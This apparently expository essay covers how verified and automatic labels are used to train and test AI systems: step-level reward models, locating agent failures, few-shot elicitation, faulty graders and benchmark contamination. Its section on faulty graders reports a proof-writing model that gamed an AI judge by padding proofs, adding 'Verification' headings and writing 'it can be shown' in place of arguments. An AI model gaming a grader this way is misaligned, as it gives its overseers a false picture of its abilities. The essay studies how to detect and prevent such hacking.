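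Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, labelled about 440,000 solutions without any human annotation. After each step, a model continued the solution eight times. If at least one continuation reached the known final answer, the step counted as good. This method is inexpensive and needs only the final answers, but it measures whether the model can still reach the right answer more than whether the step is correct. A model may reach the right answer despite a wrong step, or fail after a correct one.

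Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared these approaches by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. They removed training samples that overlapped with the test, which was necessary because PRM800K contains problems from MATH's test set and ProcessBench draws on it too. The ProcessBench score in the table is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. The last column shows how often the final answer was right when the model picked the best of eight solutions:

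| Source of the training labels | Training samples | ProcessBench | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Automatic continuations (the researchers' own) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| An AI judge, for the same 860,000 solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels gave by far the best result on ProcessBench, with the fewest samples. On the hardest problems, the model trained on Math-Shepherd identified the first wrong step in only 4% of the faulty solutions and classified 95% of the sound ones as correct, for an F1 score of 7.7.

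The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels, because the sets also contain different solutions. Only the second and third rows use the same solutions, and there the AI judge's labels were 6.4 points better than those from automatic continuations.

The choice of test mattered as much as the choice of labels. On the best-of-eight test, shown in the last column, the four models differ by less than two points, and the one trained on human labels comes third. This test checks only final answers, so it doesn't penalize a model for approving a solution with a bad step and a right answer. A developer who used only this test would have concluded that the cheap labels were just as good. The verified set, with 3,400 items, was large enough to show the difference.

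Automatic labels improved a great deal once the researchers discarded the doubtful ones, keeping a solution only if the continuations and the AI judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 samples passed, and a model trained on these did about as well as one trained on all the AI judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on data filtered this way, scored 73.5, compared with 56.5 for human labels. Human labels were better sample for sample, but developers can produce and filter enough automatic labels to make up for the difference.

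### Finding where an AI agent went wrong

The same pairing exists for failures of AI agents. When several agents fail at a shared task, a developer wants to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts identify both for 184 failures, in a set called Who&When. The experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements.

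Labelling 2,000 failures for training at that rate would take over 900 hours. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced more than 2,000 automatically. They had a model correct the steps of a failed run one at a time from the beginning, and the first correction that turned the failure into a success marked the decisive mistake. They also used a program to damage one step of a successful run. If the run then failed, they labelled the damaged step as the decisive mistake.

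They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these labels and tested it on Who&When. When shown the task's correct solution, the model found the decisive step in 42.9% of failures of automatically designed agent teams, up from 4.0% before training. On failures of a hand-built team, it found 20.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4 found 17.2%. These percentages fit a subset of 58 failures, so the lead amounts to two items. The verified set was large enough to show that training had helped a lot, but too small to show which model was better. Both datasets take tasks from GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, so the model may have trained on some of the test tasks, though not on the same runs.

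A verified test from a separate source is especially useful here because automatic labels can contain hidden shortcuts. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When. Its makers created its 12,326 failures (count from *ReCast*, 2026) by inserting errors into successful runs. In one of its agent systems, the agent's written reasoning always continued up to the inserted error and almost always stopped there. A rule that picks the last step with any written reasoning, and ignores the content, is therefore right in 310 of that system's 311 runs.

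Xu and Gao trained small models on these labels. The models scored 99.7% to 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1, which had no such training. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while untrained ones lost at most 9. Although the training and test runs had no tasks in common, the split didn't expose the shortcut, because the same procedure had produced both halves and the shortcut was present in each.

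In another benchmark, AFTraj, a simple classifier given only the words of one turn at a time beat GPT-4.1 on inserted errors, 65.7% to 48.1%. On mistakes agents made on their own, the classifier scored 20.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.5%. A developer who trains on inserted errors therefore needs a test set of natural failures, even if it is small.

### When a few good examples are enough

The argument that small sets teach too little has important exceptions. The LIMA (2023) and s1 (2025) projects each fine-tuned a large model on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, LIMA to make the model follow requests and s1 to make it reason at length. A set this small can be enough because the model already has most of the ability from its earlier training and only needs to learn when to use it. Researchers call this kind of training *elicitation*.

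Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to spend a fixed labelling budget on it. Their tasks were yes-or-no questions about language and general knowledge. A correct label cost one unit of money, and a weak label, which came from a much smaller model, cost a tenth as much. They trained Llama 3 8B first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mixture at each budget:

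| Budget (in correct labels) | Share of weak labels in the best mixture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Buying only weak labels worked best with a small budget, which could not cover enough correct labels to train the model. With a large budget, correct labels alone were best. At 257 units, the best result came from about 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones. The prices somewhat understate the cost of weak labels, because they leave out the 8,000 correct labels needed to train the small model, which a real project would also have to buy.

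Stronger models needed fewer examples. On MMLU, 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably elicit Llama 3 8B's full ability, but 256 elicited most of Llama 3 70B's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy after ten examples, although its earlier training may have made this format especially easy. Today's models are much stronger than any of these, so a few hundred verified examples could well be enough to elicit an ability they already have.

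This is a good reason to have experts write some training examples, but a weaker reason to train on existing test items. Elicitation works when the model already has the ability, but HLE and FrontierMath looked for questions that models could not answer. If a few hundred examples are enough, experts can also write easier ones at lower cost and keep the test items out of training.

### Training against a faulty grader

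A grader accurate enough for a test can still be too unreliable for training. In a test, wrongly accepting 3% of answers adds at most 3 percentage points to the score. In training, the model makes many thousands of attempts, and the kinds of answers that earn a reward become more common, including wrong ones that the grader accepts.

The Chinese company MiniMax observed this while training a model to write mathematical proofs. *MaxProof*, its account of the project, describes an early attempt in which a single AI judge scored proofs against a marking scheme. The training scores kept rising, but the share of proofs that scored high in training and low with an independent grader grew from 2.9% to 8.0%.

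The model had learned to write in ways that raised the judge's scores. Its proofs grew from 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and 70% to 80% of them had numbered step headings and sections called "Verification". The share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. At difficult points, the model wrote phrases like "it can be shown" instead of an argument. A check of the judge before training would have found the 2.9% but not the later increase, because the model had not yet started writing such proofs.

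For its next model, M3, MiniMax made the grading much less likely to approve bad proofs, although this meant rejecting more good ones. A program first gives zero to outputs with obvious defects, and a model rewrites the rest in a uniform format so that style can't influence the grade. Three differently configured graders then score each proof, and the lowest score counts. If each grader approved 10% of bad proofs and rejected 10% of good ones, independently of the others, together they would approve 0.1% of the bad proofs and reject about 27% of the good ones.

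MiniMax accepts some wrong rejections because they mostly slow learning, while wrong approvals give the model something to exploit. It also discards groups of attempts with nearly equal scores, since the small differences are probably noise.

*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 US olympiad, both above the threshold for a human gold medal. These scores also depend on a search in which the model writes, criticises and repairs many proofs before choosing one. They show that training with AI graders can work well, but they don't isolate the contribution of the stricter grading.

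*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares graders more directly, on medical and science questions. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the training reward rose sharply, while the score from a stronger panel of graders rose much less and then levelled off. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the training reward and the panel's score rose together. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) proposes an audit to detect a dangerous grader before anyone trains a model against it.

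A verified set is useful in such a project even though the model never trains on it. If experts have graded a few hundred attempts, the developer can compare the automatic grader's scores with theirs before training begins. Repeating the comparison on new attempts during training shows whether the model has started to exploit the grader. Experts have to grade these new attempts at each stage, because the old ones no longer resemble what the model writes.

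### Keeping test items out of training data

The simplest protection is to divide the items into separate sets for training, for choosing between versions and for the final test. Items that share a source belong in the same set. *ReCast*, for example, splits 6,257 of Who&When Pro's failures into 5,006 for training and 1,251 for testing, and keeps all runs of the same task together. Splitting makes the test score less precise. Testing on half of 500 verified items instead of all of them widens the interval around a score of 80% from ±3.5 points to ±5.0.

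Keeping the items private protects them better, but the items must be original, outsiders can't scrutinize them, and the builder has to run every new model on them or trust someone else to do it. OpenAI mentions GDPval, for which experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. This takes expert time both to write the tasks and to grade each model's results.

Builders who want to publish their items can put them behind a password, so that programs collecting web pages for training data don't pick them up. They can also add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text, to every file of the benchmark. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. Adding the string takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers filter for it and people who copy the items copy the string too. It would not have protected SWE-bench,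 because the original bug reports and repairs were already on GitHub without a canary string.

Fresh items avoid the problem for a while. Lightman and colleagues also tested their model on 234 questions from recent American school examinations and mathematics contests that appeared after the model's original training data was collected. The model that judged individual steps chose a correct solution for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for one that judged only whole solutions. The step-judging model had also done better on MATH, so familiarity with the MATH problems was less likely to explain the result.

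Published exams provide such questions for free, but they soon end up in training data and are too easy for the strongest models. Builders have to pay experts to write harder new items, and every replacement makes new scores less comparable with old ones. Detecting contamination also requires many new items. If a model scores 80% on 200 old items and 70% on 200 new ones of equal difficulty, the 95% interval for the gap is ±8.4 points, so even a 10-point drop barely exceeds sampling error.

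Once a builder has replaced a test, developers can freely train on the old items. By then the strongest models can usually solve most of them, so the items are mainly useful for training smaller models.
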